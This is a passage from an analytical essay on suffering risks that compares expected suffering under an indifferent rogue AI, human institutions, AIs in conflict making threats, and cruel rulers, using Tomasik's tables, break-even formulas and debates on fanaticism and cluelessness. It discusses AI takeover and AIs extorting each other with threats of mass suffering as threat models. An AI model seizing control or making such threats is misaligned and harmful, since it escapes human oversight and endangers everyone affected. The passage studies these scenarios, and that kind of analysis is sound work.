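| Extreme behaviour, such as spending everything on physics | −10 | – |
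| Wild animals on Earth and other planets | – | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | – | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the universe larger or longer-lived | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik didn't add up the columns. The human-inspired future comes out about 9% worse, a gap far too small to mean anything when every input is a guess. Three changes show how easily the result moves:

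| Change | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | −210 | −228.2 |
| Nobody runs simulations for their own sake | −210 | −128.2 |
| The rogue AI wants less of something | −60 | −228.2 |
| No unforeseen discoveries | −110 | −208.2 |

The first change reverses the ranking. Lowering the estimate for these simulations from 100 units to 81 would be enough to make the human-inspired future rank as the better one.

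The second change concerns what Tomasik calls a minimiser, an AI whose goal is to get rid of something. An AI that wanted to eliminate cancer, for instance, would prefer a smaller universe with less room for cancer. He suggests replacing the rogue AI's −100 for new physics with perhaps +50, if expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it. The human-inspired future would then cause almost four times as much suffering as the rogue AI. He guesses that minimisers are less common than AIs that want more of something, but doesn't know by how much. If a fifth of rogue AIs were minimisers, the average total across all rogue AIs would be −180.

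The last change removes the discoveries that nobody can describe yet. These subtract 100 units from the rogue AI future's score and a net 20 from the human-inspired future's. Without them, the human-inspired future is nearly twice as bad as the rogue AI one, so the two totals are close only because of the least supported estimates. The rogue AI's 100 units are also an expected value. They could represent a 1% chance of 10,000 units, in which case a typical rogue AI would score −110 and a rare one −10,110.

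Neither list includes near misses. Tomasik mentions them right after the lists as a possible source of immense suffering, but gives no number. The lists also omit threats between AIs, and his 15 units for sadists are not an estimate for a dictatorship. The lists therefore cover only an indifferent AI and a future run by humane people, not the other three futures. He says that his analysis has "huge error bars" and that something he hasn't mentioned might dominate everything else.

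### How rare a near-ideal future might be

In 2018 Lukas Gloor estimated the odds of a future that uses space almost as well as possible. Such a future would contain close to the greatest possible amount of happiness, or of whatever else people value, though it could also contain some suffering. He judged it about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which settling space leads to much less happiness.

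If those two groups cover every spacefaring future, the near-ideal one has a chance of 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. Gloor's own impression was closer to 1 in 100, and he moved towards 1 in 40 because other people were more optimistic. He thought people were bad at escaping destructive competition, even when escaping it would benefit everyone. He also named some events that might persuade him to go as high as 10%:

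- A country eliminates poverty through redistribution without serious side effects.
- Many countries outlaw factory farming within a couple of decades, especially for moral reasons.
- A major jurisdiction restricts certain algorithms for fear of creating sentient minds.
- Progress in alignment makes most AI safety researchers much more optimistic.

The other 97.6% includes happy civilisations that waste most of their resources and mostly happy civilisations with pockets of misery, so the figure is not the probability of an s-risk. Gloor thinks futures with astronomical suffering and hardly any happiness are also very rare.

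The figure matters in his argument because it could make even a classical utilitarian downside-focused. But whether it does also depends on two further guesses, the value of a near-ideal future and the average value of all the others. Suppose a near-ideal future has a 1 in 41 chance and is worth +1,000. If the others average −10, the expected value is 1,000/41 − 10 × 40/41, or about +15. If they average −30, it is about −5.

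### Extinction as the zero point

If humanity died out and nobody else ever settled space, there would be no suffering there. Extinction is therefore a natural zero point for comparing spacefaring futures, although wild animals on Earth could still suffer. This zero point doesn't apply if a rogue AI kills everyone, because the AI would probably settle space itself.

If only suffering counts, almost any spacefaring future with sentient minds has negative value, since it adds suffering where there was none. The disagreement is mostly about whether happiness can outweigh that suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that it probably can in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They added up everyone's welfare, counting new happy lives as good and new miserable ones as bad, and estimated the total in two ways.

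Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagined today's world spreading through space with its people, farms and wildlife. They estimated that there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every person, so the result depends almost entirely on how much weight an insect gets. The future was good overall when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and bad when they used the square root of that number. A honeybee gets 1/86,000 of a person's weight under the first method and about 1/293 under the second. They say that changing other assumptions could also reverse the result, and they draw no conclusion from this model.

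Their second method starts from what future decision-makers would want. Those decision-makers might share the values we would hold after long reflection, care about things we consider neutral, or want exactly what we think is bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the last case very unlikely, because there are vastly more ways for values to differ from ours than to be the reverse of ours. On their argument, people with power would create far more minds designed for happiness than for misery.

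They accept that sentient workers and other powerless beings might greatly outnumber the powerful, and that nobody knows whether such beings would be happy by default. They hope that minds designed for happiness would gain much more welfare per unit of resources than suffering workers would lose. For example, if a civilisation spent 10% of its resources on workers who lose 1 unit of welfare per unit of resources, and 0.1% on blissful minds who gain 100, the two would cancel out. A gain of 200 would make the future good overall, and a gain of 50 would make it bad. There is no experimental evidence on which is more realistic.

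Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views that add up welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They accept that its expected value is negative on views that strongly prioritise preventing suffering, at least if space is empty now.

### DiGiovanni's reply

Anthony DiGiovanni answered them in a 2021 critique, first questioning the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. In one hypothetical population, a billion people have superb lives, each worth +100, for a total of 100 billion. In another, 2 billion people have lives of pure suffering, each worth −100, and 40 trillion have lives barely worth living, each worth +0.01. The second population's total is 200 billion (−200 billion plus 400 billion), so simple addition ranks it above the first.

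Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and DiGiovanni considers it a strong reason to doubt simple addition. He favours views on which no amount of pleasure can outweigh the most intense suffering. Giving suffering, for example, ten times the weight wouldn't avoid the problem, because adding ten times as many people with barely good lives would bring it back. He grants that every theory in this area has some conclusion that is hard to accept, and he asks readers to be more uncertain rather than certain that he is right.

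He also argues that even people who think happiness can compensate for suffering should be less optimistic. Many of them think a good life needs several things, such as freedom, friendship, knowledge and real achievement, and would refuse to spend their lives in a pleasant simulation. But intense physical pain is bad by itself, however simple the mind that feels it. A future could therefore easily lack most of these goods and still contain a great deal of suffering.

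DiGiovanni doubts that moral progress will solve the problem. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand.

He thinks wild animals are one of the strongest arguments on the other side. If people survived, left nature on Earth and used biotechnology to improve animals' lives, there might be much less suffering than if people vanished and nature continued. But he notes that people might also spread wildlife. He supposes a one in a million chance that they fill a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or run simulations on that scale. The expected amount of added wildlife is then one Earth's worth, which cancels the benefit even if people remove all animal suffering here. If the chance or the number of planets were smaller, human survival could still reduce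 expected wild-animal suffering.

DiGiovanni concludes that preventing extinction isn't robustly good. But he firmly opposes trying to cause extinction, because an attempt would be uncooperative toward people with other values, could trigger catastrophes that leave survivors in a worse world, and would discredit concern for suffering. Tomasik likewise wants people who worry about suffering to bargain with those who want to settle space, offering support in return for stronger safeguards.

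### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Someone who expects the future to be bad might still want humanity to survive, because wiser descendants could decide against settling space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled the value of keeping that choice open, and put it at 0.07 if the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

If the future's value follows a bell curve centred on zero, descendants who always knew the outcome in advance and always stopped when it was bad would make the choice worth about 0.22, roughly three times the model's figure.

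Some writers consider the benefit of not settling space small, because the people most willing to stop would probably have settled it humanely anyway, while a rogue AI or a sadistic dictator wouldn't stop. Gloor made the same objection in 2018, and DiGiovanni agrees with it. Stopping would also require everyone to cooperate, since a single group could start settlement by launching its own probes. This is one of the few points on which optimists and pessimists nearly agree.

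### Catastrophes that only delay settlement

Most disasters wouldn't kill everyone. Gloor estimated a chance of about 80–93% that a large-scale catastrophe from nuclear war or biotechnology would only delay space settlement. Survivors could rebuild, though it might take much longer without easily accessible fossil fuels, and a delay of centuries would matter little because galaxies last for billions of years.

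This figure determines how much worse a rebuilt civilisation must be for prevention to reduce suffering. Let d be the chance that survivors rebuild and settle space, and let h be the suffering they would cause, as a multiple of what our present civilisation would cause. If we ignore suffering on Earth, preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering when

d × h > 1

If d is 80%, h has to be above 1.25, and if d is 93%, h has to be above about 1.08. The rebuilt civilisation would therefore need to cause only 8% to 25% more suffering than ours for prevention to be worthwhile even to someone who cares only about suffering. Gloor thought a rebuilt civilisation would probably be worse, but tentatively judged that it wouldn't be worse by enough. Nobody can predict the suffering of a future civilisation to within 25%, so he could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

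He also wrote that preventing all such catastrophes would make settling space 10–20% more likely. That would follow only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. If there were a 10% chance of one, preventing it would make settlement about 0.7% to 2% more likely, and the effect on suffering would shrink in proportion.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more worried about what survivors would be like. Scarcity might push them into an arms race over AI, and they might have lost the values of open societies. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing global catastrophes is about half as large as that of preventing extinction itself. They add that this doesn't apply to misaligned AI, which is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors who rebuild.

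### If someone else would settle space

Human extinction is a poor zero point for comparing futures if another civilisation would replace us. Other animals on Earth could evolve to our level over hundreds of millions of years, or aliens could arrive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such a civilisation to share fewer of our values than our descendants would, and argue that this should change pessimists' views more than optimists'.

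Suppose a pessimist values human settlement at −10 and alien settlement at −20, and puts the chance of alien settlement after human extinction at 40%. The expected value of extinction is then −8, so human survival makes things worse by only 2 units. Ignoring aliens, the difference would be 10. An optimist might accept the same 40% chance but value human settlement at +10 and alien settlement at +5. Extinction then has an expected value of +2, which reduces the benefit of survival from 10 to 8.

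Tomasik calculated how likely aliens would have to be for settling space before them to reduce suffering. He supposed that compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering as aliens would. If such humans were sure to be in charge, settling space would reduce suffering whenever the chance of aliens was above 50%. But he thought a rogue AI or ruthless competition could easily take over, and supposed a 50% chance of an outcome as bad as the alien one. Settling space would then cause an expected 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much suffering as aliens would, so the chance of aliens would have to be above 75%. He doubted that anyone could justify a figure that high, given how little we know about why we see no aliens.

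If aliens were equally likely to lose control to a rogue AI, the threshold would depend on how much suffering such an AI causes. It would return to 50% if rogue AIs caused no suffering, and rise to about 83% if they caused twice as much as the aliens themselves.

DiGiovanni puts the same condition more simply. Someone who thinks human settlement would be bad should still prefer it if

x > 1/p

where p is the chance that others settle space after our extinction, and x is how many times worse they would be. At a p of 75%, they would have to be a third worse, as in Tomasik's example. DiGiovanni adds that later arrivals would reach fewer galaxies, because cosmic expansion would have carried more of them out of range, so the others would have to be somewhat worse than the formula implies.

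For a rogue AI that destroys humanity and spreads through space, p is close to 1 and the AI doesn't need millions of years to evolve. The test is then whether x is above 1, which is the original comparison between an indifferent AI and a human future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the human future would be better on nearly all moral views. DiGiovanni finds it plausible, "though very tentatively so", that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering. He refers readers to the essay that contains Tomasik's two lists, so his judgement shouldn't count as independent support for them.

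### Suffering that may already exist beyond Earth

Settling space could reduce suffering if suffering already exists there. The philosopher David Pearce imagined "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would travel to other planets and relieve the suffering of wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that people might also discover that things we now ignore matter morally, perhaps even basic physical processes. They think this possibility matters most to people who prioritise reducing suffering, because settling space would then have a benefit that doesn't depend on creating happy lives.

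Their rough calculation assumed that future people would devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would endorse after reflection as to opposite ones. (This 40 is unrelated to Gloor's.) On these assumptions, people would relieve more suffering than they caused. DiGiovanni accepted the other steps but thought the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, which reversed the result. The tipping point therefore lies between 10 and 40, and neither side has evidence precise enough to show whether the actual ratio is above or below it.

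DiGiovanni's ratio is lower because he thinks helpers might do harm. A civilisation that survives long enough to settle space probably values life and growth, so its idea of helping alien animals might be to give them more planets to live on. He still counts the possibility of rescue as a point in favour of human survival.

Tomasik is doubtful about rescue missions for other reasons. Nobody has found alien life, and most of it might resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien nature alone, and other people might not pay for a rescue unless they also wanted the planet's resources. Terraforming and seeding could create wild animals on dead planets. He thinks capsules of simple life would be easier to send out than probes that could transform an ecosystem.

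He also argues that settlers could rescue every suffering animal within reach and still increase total suffering, because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. Suppose settlers ended all suffering on a planet that, like Earth, received one two-billionth of its star's light, and then used the star's entire output for computing. Total suffering would rise if the computing caused more than one two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the wildlife had.

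An AI could end alien animals' suffering without meaning to. DiGiovanni notes that people have plausibly reduced the number of wild animals on Earth by building cities, and that a spacefaring civilisation might reduce the number of alien animals by mining planets. An indifferent AI would mine them too, so this effect does little to favour a human future, though deliberate rescues would favour one. Aliens might also be running painful simulations, and Tomasik thinks humans could perhaps persuade them to be more humane, since he expects humans to be more empathetic than the average civilisation.

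### MacAskill and the Better Futures essays

The philosopher William MacAskill concluded in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the good in the future outweighs the bad in expectation, mainly because people often pursue good things for their own sake but seldom pursue bad things that way. Someone who buys factory-farmed meat, for example, wants the meat, not the animals' suffering. MacAskill granted that the worst futures might be more bad than the best are good, but he thought the best were much more likely.

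This argument resembles the one Brauner and Grosse-Holz made from people's preferences, and it has the same limits. It works well against the fear that many people would create suffering on purpose, but less well against the fear that they would cause it because they don't care, which is how factory farming arose.

Even if MacAskill is right about the balance, the amount of suffering could still be immense, as in the earlier example of a civilisation that spends 0.01% of its resources on simulations with suffering characters and the rest on good lives.

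In 2025 MacAskill returned to the subject in a series called *Better Futures*, published by Forethought, with Fin Moorhouse as co-author of some of the essays. MacAskill separates the chance that we survive from how well the future goes if we do. He measures the second on a scale where 0 is no better than extinction and 1 is about the best we could achieve. In his illustration, we have an 80% chance of surviving but would achieve only 10% of the possible value:

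0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Guaranteeing survival would raise the total to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Achieving the full value without changing the odds of survival would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why someone who expects humanity to survive might still think much of the future's value is at risk.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a civilisation has to get many things right to come anywhere near the best possible future. It might be rich and free but mistreat its digital minds, leave most of space unused, or create the wrong kinds of lives. They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors. A future that did 80% as well as possible on each of five independent factors would achieve only 33% (0.8⁵) of the best possible value, and one that failed completely on any factor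 would have no value.

That agrees with DiGiovanni's claim that good futures need many conditions at once, and with Gloor's pessimism about near-ideal ones, but we can't infer from the score how much suffering to expect. A score of 0.1 could describe contented people who never left the Solar System and hardly suffered, or a galaxy where 0.6 of happiness offset 0.5 of suffering, which would be an s-risk on any definition.

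In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will converge on the right values but are more hopeful about trade. Groups with different aims could exchange resources so that each got most of what it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could destroy much of this benefit, for reasons similar to those in the game between the extorter and its target, but they don't estimate how likely such threats are.

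### Stated probabilities of an s-risk

No representative survey or forecasting tournament appears to have included a question about how likely an s-risk is. The existing estimates come from individuals, and most are for a different question. Tomasik, for instance, gives a 70% chance that space settlement would increase total suffering if it happened. He doesn't say how likely settlement is, and the 70% includes futures with moderate suffering as well as the worst ones.

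The closest published comparisons are surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them about the long-run effects of AI that could outperform people at every task. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. We can't extract the probability of an s-risk from that answer, because the question groups extinction with worse fates, which some respondents may have had in mind. Respondents might even have counted a mostly happy future with a suffering minority of 10²⁰ minds as "good".

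The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated risks up to 2100. The median expert gave human extinction a 6% chance, and the median forecaster gave it 1%. The organisers also asked about catastrophes that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Neither question covers futures in which people survive but suffer, or in which machines suffer.

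A better survey would have to specify a threshold, ask separately about settlement and digital sentience, and distinguish a bad minority from a future that is bad overall. It would still measure opinion, because nobody has a record of predicting anything like this, but it would draw on more people. Even the published estimates that disagree come from a small group who had read one another's work. Tomasik and Gloor both commented on drafts of the article by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and Brauner and Tomasik commented on Gloor's.

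## The factors that decide the comparison

Changing a single entry in Tomasik's lists reversed his ranking, so it matters which features of a future most affect the total suffering. The table compares the five futures on four of these features, and every entry is a judgement.

| In control | Sentient share | Suffering rate | By-product or aim | Can anyone correct errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI | Probably tiny, with a small chance of being large | Possibly high, since nobody minds | By-product | Only errors that hinder the AI's goal |
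| Cooperative human institutions | Probably large | Probably lower, except for beings people overlook | Mostly by-product | Yes, until settlers or machines are out of reach |
| AI that almost shares human values | Probably large | Anywhere from near zero to near one | By-product, or aim if the goal is reversed | Only while people can still switch it off |
| AIs in conflict | Small if threats work, perhaps large if they fail | Near one for minds made to carry out threats | Aim, as a means to something else | Rarely, because a threat works best if nobody can cancel it |
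| Cruel or fanatical people | Depends on the ruler's wishes | Near one for victims, unknown for workers | Aim for victims, by-product for workers | Not while the ruler is secure |

### The break-even rate

Suppose an indifferent AI and human institutions would control the same resources for the same length of time, and suffering would be equally intense under both. Only the sentient share, s, and the suffering rate, r, then affect the comparison. With H for the human-run future and A for the AI's, the human-run future contains less suffering only if

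s_H × r_H < s_A × r_A

or, after dividing both sides by s_H,

r_H < r_A × (s_A / s_H)

To pass this test, human institutions have to lower the suffering rate by a larger factor than they raise the sentient share. Suppose they ran sentient minds on 50% of their computing and the AI did so on 0.01%, and the AI's minds spent 30% of their time in severe suffering. The human share is 5,000 times as high, so the minds run by human institutions would have to spend less than 0.006% of their time (30% / 5,000) in severe suffering. These inputs are all invented, and the 30% is far higher than the 0.1% in earlier examples, which makes the test easier for human institutions to pass.

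The break-even rate is 0.006%, which is equivalent to each mind spending about 32 minutes a year in severe suffering, or to one mind in about 17,000 suffering severely all the time and the rest never. This rate is within Fabiano and Clare's range for the share of human life-years that women have spent in labour. A civilisation could therefore still fail the test if it ended all severe suffering except one kind that was as common as labour has been.

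The ability to correct errors matters because r_H is an average over the whole future. Suppose human institutions began with the AI's rate of 0.3 and eventually ended severe suffering for good. If their civilisation lasted 2.5 billion years at a constant size, they could take up to 500,000 years to end it and still break even. But if they left one mind in 10,000 in permanent agony, they would not break even, however quickly they helped everyone else.

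### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Break-even human rate | Severe suffering per mind per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00006 | 32 minutes |
| AI's sentient share is 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.2 milliseconds |
| AI's sentient share is 1% | 0.006 | 2.2 days |
| AI's suffering rate is 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 seconds |
| AI's suffering rate is 100% | 0.0002 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
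| Human sentient share is 1% | 0.003 | 26 hours |
| Humans use a tenth of the AI's resources | 0.0006 | 5 hours |

The AI's sentient share has the largest effect. The two values in the table differ by a factor of a billion, and people have argued seriously for both a tiny share and a substantial one. A well-supported theory of which computations are sentient would narrow the range most. Engineers could then check whether a system without those computations can still adapt to new problems. It would also help to know whether AI systems trained on human writing would want company.

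The AI's suffering rate can rise only about threefold from 0.3, but it could fall to zero. The most useful evidence would show whether capable learners need anything like pain. Behaviour alone can't show that, so estimating the rate also requires a theory of sentience.

Evidence about the human share is easier to collect. Birth rates, the demand for simulated worlds and people's willingness to live as emulations would all affect that share. The best evidence about the human suffering rate would be what societies do when a humane design costs more than a trivial amount. Their treatment of farmed animals so far is discouraging, and they have hardly faced this choice with AI systems.

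Resources could matter more than all of these factors. If people stayed in the Solar System while the AI would have filled the Milky Way, the break-even rate would be far above one, so the human-run future would contain less suffering even if everyone in it were in constant agony.

Changing one input at a time can mislead, because some inputs would change together. In an earlier example, the AI's expected share of 0.0001 came almost entirely from a 1% chance that the share was 1%. The share might be that high because the AI wanted company, and it might then treat its companions fairly well. If they suffered severely for 1% of the time instead of 30%, the AI's expected suffering would be 30 times lower, and the break-even human rate would fall to about one minute a year. Multiplying the average share by the average rate would miss this.

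### Why rare deliberate harm can dominate

With the original inputs, the indifferent AI turns 0.0001 × 0.3, or 0.00003, of its capacity into severe suffering. Now add a 1% chance of a conflict in which a tenth of all resources go into producing suffering. The expected contribution is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

which is about 33 times the indifferent AI's total. The indifferent AI runs few sentient minds, which suffer only part of the time, whereas an extorter carrying out a threat would put all the computing it used into agony. If the conflict did happen, it would cause over 3,000 times as much suffering as the indifferent AI, so even a small chance of it matters.

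The same calculation gives the probability at which other rare cases would match the indifferent AI's 0.00003:

| Case | Resources turned into severe suffering | Probability needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| AI with human values reversed | All | 1 in 33,000 |
| Conflict between AIs | A tenth | 1 in 3,300 |
| Cruel ruler | A hundredth | 1 in 330 |
| A few sadists after an equal division of space | A millionth | Could not match even if certain |

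The resource amounts are also guesses, and they matter as much as the probabilities. If a conflict used only a millionth of all resources, perhaps because most threats worked, a 1% chance of it would add 10⁻⁸, which is 3,000 times less than the indifferent AI's total.

Conflict also affects the ranking of the other two futures, because either could end in one. Let c be the chance of such a conflict. The human-run future then contains less expected suffering only if, approximately,

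0.5 × r_H + 0.1 × c_H < 0.00003 + 0.1 × c_A

Suppose human institutions eliminated all other severe suffering, so that r_H was zero. Their future would still be worse if their chance of conflict were 1.04% and the indifferent AI's were 1%. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to tell them apart, and we don't even know which future has the higher one. Human institutions are easier to extort with threats of suffering, but they may be better at making peace.

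Probabilities this small are hard to estimate from experience. If we knew of 10,000 similar civilisations that had spread through space without such a conflict, we could be about 95% confident that its chance was below 1 in 3,300, but we have no such record. The ranking may therefore depend mainly on the input we know least about, and better evidence about factories, workers or moral progress wouldn't change that.

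DiGiovanni states a related assumption in his guide, that focusing on worst cases makes sense if turning a worst-case future into a typical one would prevent much more suffering than removing all suffering from a typical one. In the example, preventing the conflict would remove 0.001, while perfecting the indifferent AI's future would remove 0.00003. But he also gives reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. There is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. The second reason is stronger against sadism than against extortion, where causing suffering is only a means to another goal.

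### False precision

A figure such as 0.00006 comes from three guesses, although it looks like a measurement. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled, it would typically be wrong by a factor of about 50. People may also remember the number and forget where it came from, so giving the number could do more harm than saying "we don't know".

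But a comparison without numbers still relies on the same guesses. Someone who says that an indifferent AI would obviously cause more suffering than humanity is assuming that the human suffering rate is below the break-even rate, even if they haven't worked out the break-even rate. Writing the guesses down lets other people see which ones they disagree with.

The break-even rate should come with a range, because combining the extreme shares and suffering rates in the sensitivity table gives values from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1. At the low end, human institutions would have to eliminate practically all severe suffering to do better than the AI. At the high end, they would do better unless everyone suffered all the time. This range is too wide for the formula alone to establish a ranking.

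Break-even analysis can still help someone with narrower views, because it doesn't require an exact value for every input. Suppose they accept the original figures for the AI and for the human share, and think the human suffering rate is between 0.1% and 10%. That whole range is above 0.006%, so they can conclude that the human-run future contains more suffering without choosing a rate. They can also work out that, at a human rate of 0.1%, the AI's sentient share would have to be above about 0.17%, or 17 times their estimate, to reverse that conclusion. Debating whether the share could be that high is more useful than debating whether the total should be 10²⁰ or 10²² years of suffering.

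### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another objection is that a reasonable person shouldn't let a remote possibility outweigh everything likely to happen. If someone can always describe a less likely and even more terrible future, the calculation may never stop. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of something enormous can be better than a certain modest good, however tiny the chance. (It has nothing to do with the ideological kind.)

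*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends this view, defining it as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some value V so large that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. In one example, a donor can give $2,000 to either of two charities. The first would provide bednets against malaria and certainly save a life. The second studies whether computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, could run happy minds forever in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

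The definition of fanaticism depends only on differences in value, so it also covers preventing suffering. A fanatic would give up the certainty of ending some present suffering for a tiny probability of preventing a large enough s-risk.

Most people find that absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to distrust a feeling that 1% is negligible, but they are weaker evidence about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where treating the chance as zero may be either a mistake or wise.

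He also gives arguments for fanaticism. One, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. A slightly lower chance again of saving an even larger number seems better still, and so on. If each trade reduces the chance by 1%, 688 trades bring it below one in a thousand, and more trades can make it as small as you like. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

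Wilkinson concedes that someone could refuse a trade, so he adds a dilemma. Doubling the value of every possible outcome shouldn't change which of two gambles is better. But someone who accepts this rule and rejects fanaticism has to draw a sharp line between probabilities. No prize with a probability just below the line, however large, would be better than the tiniest prize with a probability just above it.

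His strongest argument uses uncertainty about ancient Egypt. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and thinks that some risky option is no better than a safe one. They care about the total value of everything that ever happens, including in ancient Egypt, but are unsure how good life was there. Wilkinson shows that, if this uncertainty is spread out in a particular way, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. The risky option must then be better, even though neither option affects Egypt.

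Wilkinson applies the same reasoning to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. Before the excavations, someone could know that they would stop thinking the risky option better once their uncertainty was gone, whatever the excavations revealed, and still have to prefer it. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the Egyptian argument against objections from the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

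There are two main alternatives to fanaticism. One is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The answer then depends on how people divide up the possibilities. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a 1% chance of conflict counts, but if it is split into a hundred scenarios with a 1 in 10,000 chance each, none of them counts. The other is to cap how much any outcome can matter. Preventing a galaxy of torture could then matter less because of suffering that had already happened somewhere else, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks every victim counts equally.

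Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but we can't use his arguments to work out whether the chance of any particular catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. A related defence of relying on averages is weaker here than in ordinary charity. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and may never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson answers that many people make such choices, so across all of them even long shots will eventually succeed. But Earth's civilisation might settle space only once, and if it locked in the wrong values, it couldn't try again.

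The objection matters less for this comparison than it first seems. A 1% chance of disaster isn't tiny, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely ones. Limited resources also cap how much an unlikely scenario can add, because a future can't use more than all of its capacity to produce suffering. With equal resources and intensity, a scenario with a one in a billion chance can add at most 10⁻⁹, or 1/30,000 of the indifferent AI's 0.00003. Only new physics or far more intense suffering could make such a scenario dominate.

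The objection is stronger against decisions about what to do. A person might be able to reduce a 1% chance of conflict by only one part in a billion, and deciding whether to devote their life to that is much closer to Wilkinson's choice between charities.

The best remedy is to report rare cases separately. An estimate could list 0.00003 for ordinary suffering under the indifferent AI and 0.001 for conflict, with the assumptions behind each, instead of combining them into 0.00103. Readers who distrust the second number could then use only the first, and readers willing to let improbable outcomes dominate the total could add the two.

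### Cluelessness

The deepest objection is that we may have no idea how such distant effects would turn out, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Drawing on a 2016 paper by Hilary Greaves, DiGiovanni raises the worry that the probability of an s-risk may depend heavily on things people today can't find out. Cluelessness would undermine wide ranges as well as precise estimates, because the most important consideration might be one that nobody has thought of.

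In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) questions whether we can make the comparison at all. By "unawareness" he means that we can describe some futures only in broad terms and haven't imagined others at all. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" could mean a universe full of paperclips or one where the AI leaves humans 1% of everything it can reach. The futures we do imagine are also a biased sample, since people tend to think of ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss. DiGiovanni considers it unclear whether space settlement by humans would be better than settlement by a misaligned AI.

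He illustrates the problem with AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems in check even if their goals are wrong. He divides the future into four cases: rogue AIs lock in their values, relatively benevolent humans do, relatively malevolent humans do, or something else happens. He supposes that the research could lower the chance of the rogue case by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1 point, since it might make AI companies complacent. It could also lower the chance of the benevolent case by up to 0.5 points or raise it by up to 1 point. He says these numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and his point is that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

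His rule is to call one option better only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable set of inputs. AI control is beneficial under some sets and harmful under others, so he suspends judgement. By the same rule, we could not rank the indifferent AI against human institutions, since some combinations of inputs in the sensitivity table favour the AI and others favour the institutions.

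DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that discovering a new consideration should change our expectations about those still undiscovered. For example, someone who learns of one way a plan could backfire has some reason to suspect others. DiGiovanni is replying to the claim that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out. There is no reason to expect the remaining effects to balance exactly, and no obvious way to tell whether they are good or bad overall.

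Another reply is that DiGiovanni asks for too much. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes a question that is hard to answer from one on which nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. Showing that a question is of the second kind takes a much stronger argument than showing that it is hard. DiGiovanni's rule also lets a single extreme set of inputs block a conclusion that almost all the other sets support. He would respond that "almost all" assumes some way of weighing the sets against one another, which he thinks we lack.

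We are clueless, by his own test, when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The overall ranking of an indifferent AI against human institutions does seem to depend on such choices, since the break-even rate varies by more than 13 orders of magnitude. A narrower comparison can avoid this problem. Suppose two futures are identical except that an extorter carries out its threat by torturing people in the first and by building a platinum sphere in the second. The second contains less suffering, whatever the sentient share or the chance of conflict.

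Knowing which outcome is better doesn't tell us how to bring it about. DiGiovanni treats these as separate requirements, and a plan to replace torture with spheres could aim at the better outcome and still backfire. In his guide, he describes a way to make the second requirement easier to meet, which is to concentrate on states that could become locked in. People would then only have to predict whether their actions make such a state more likely in the near future, instead of tracing every effect for billions of years. They would still have to know which of those states contained more suffering.
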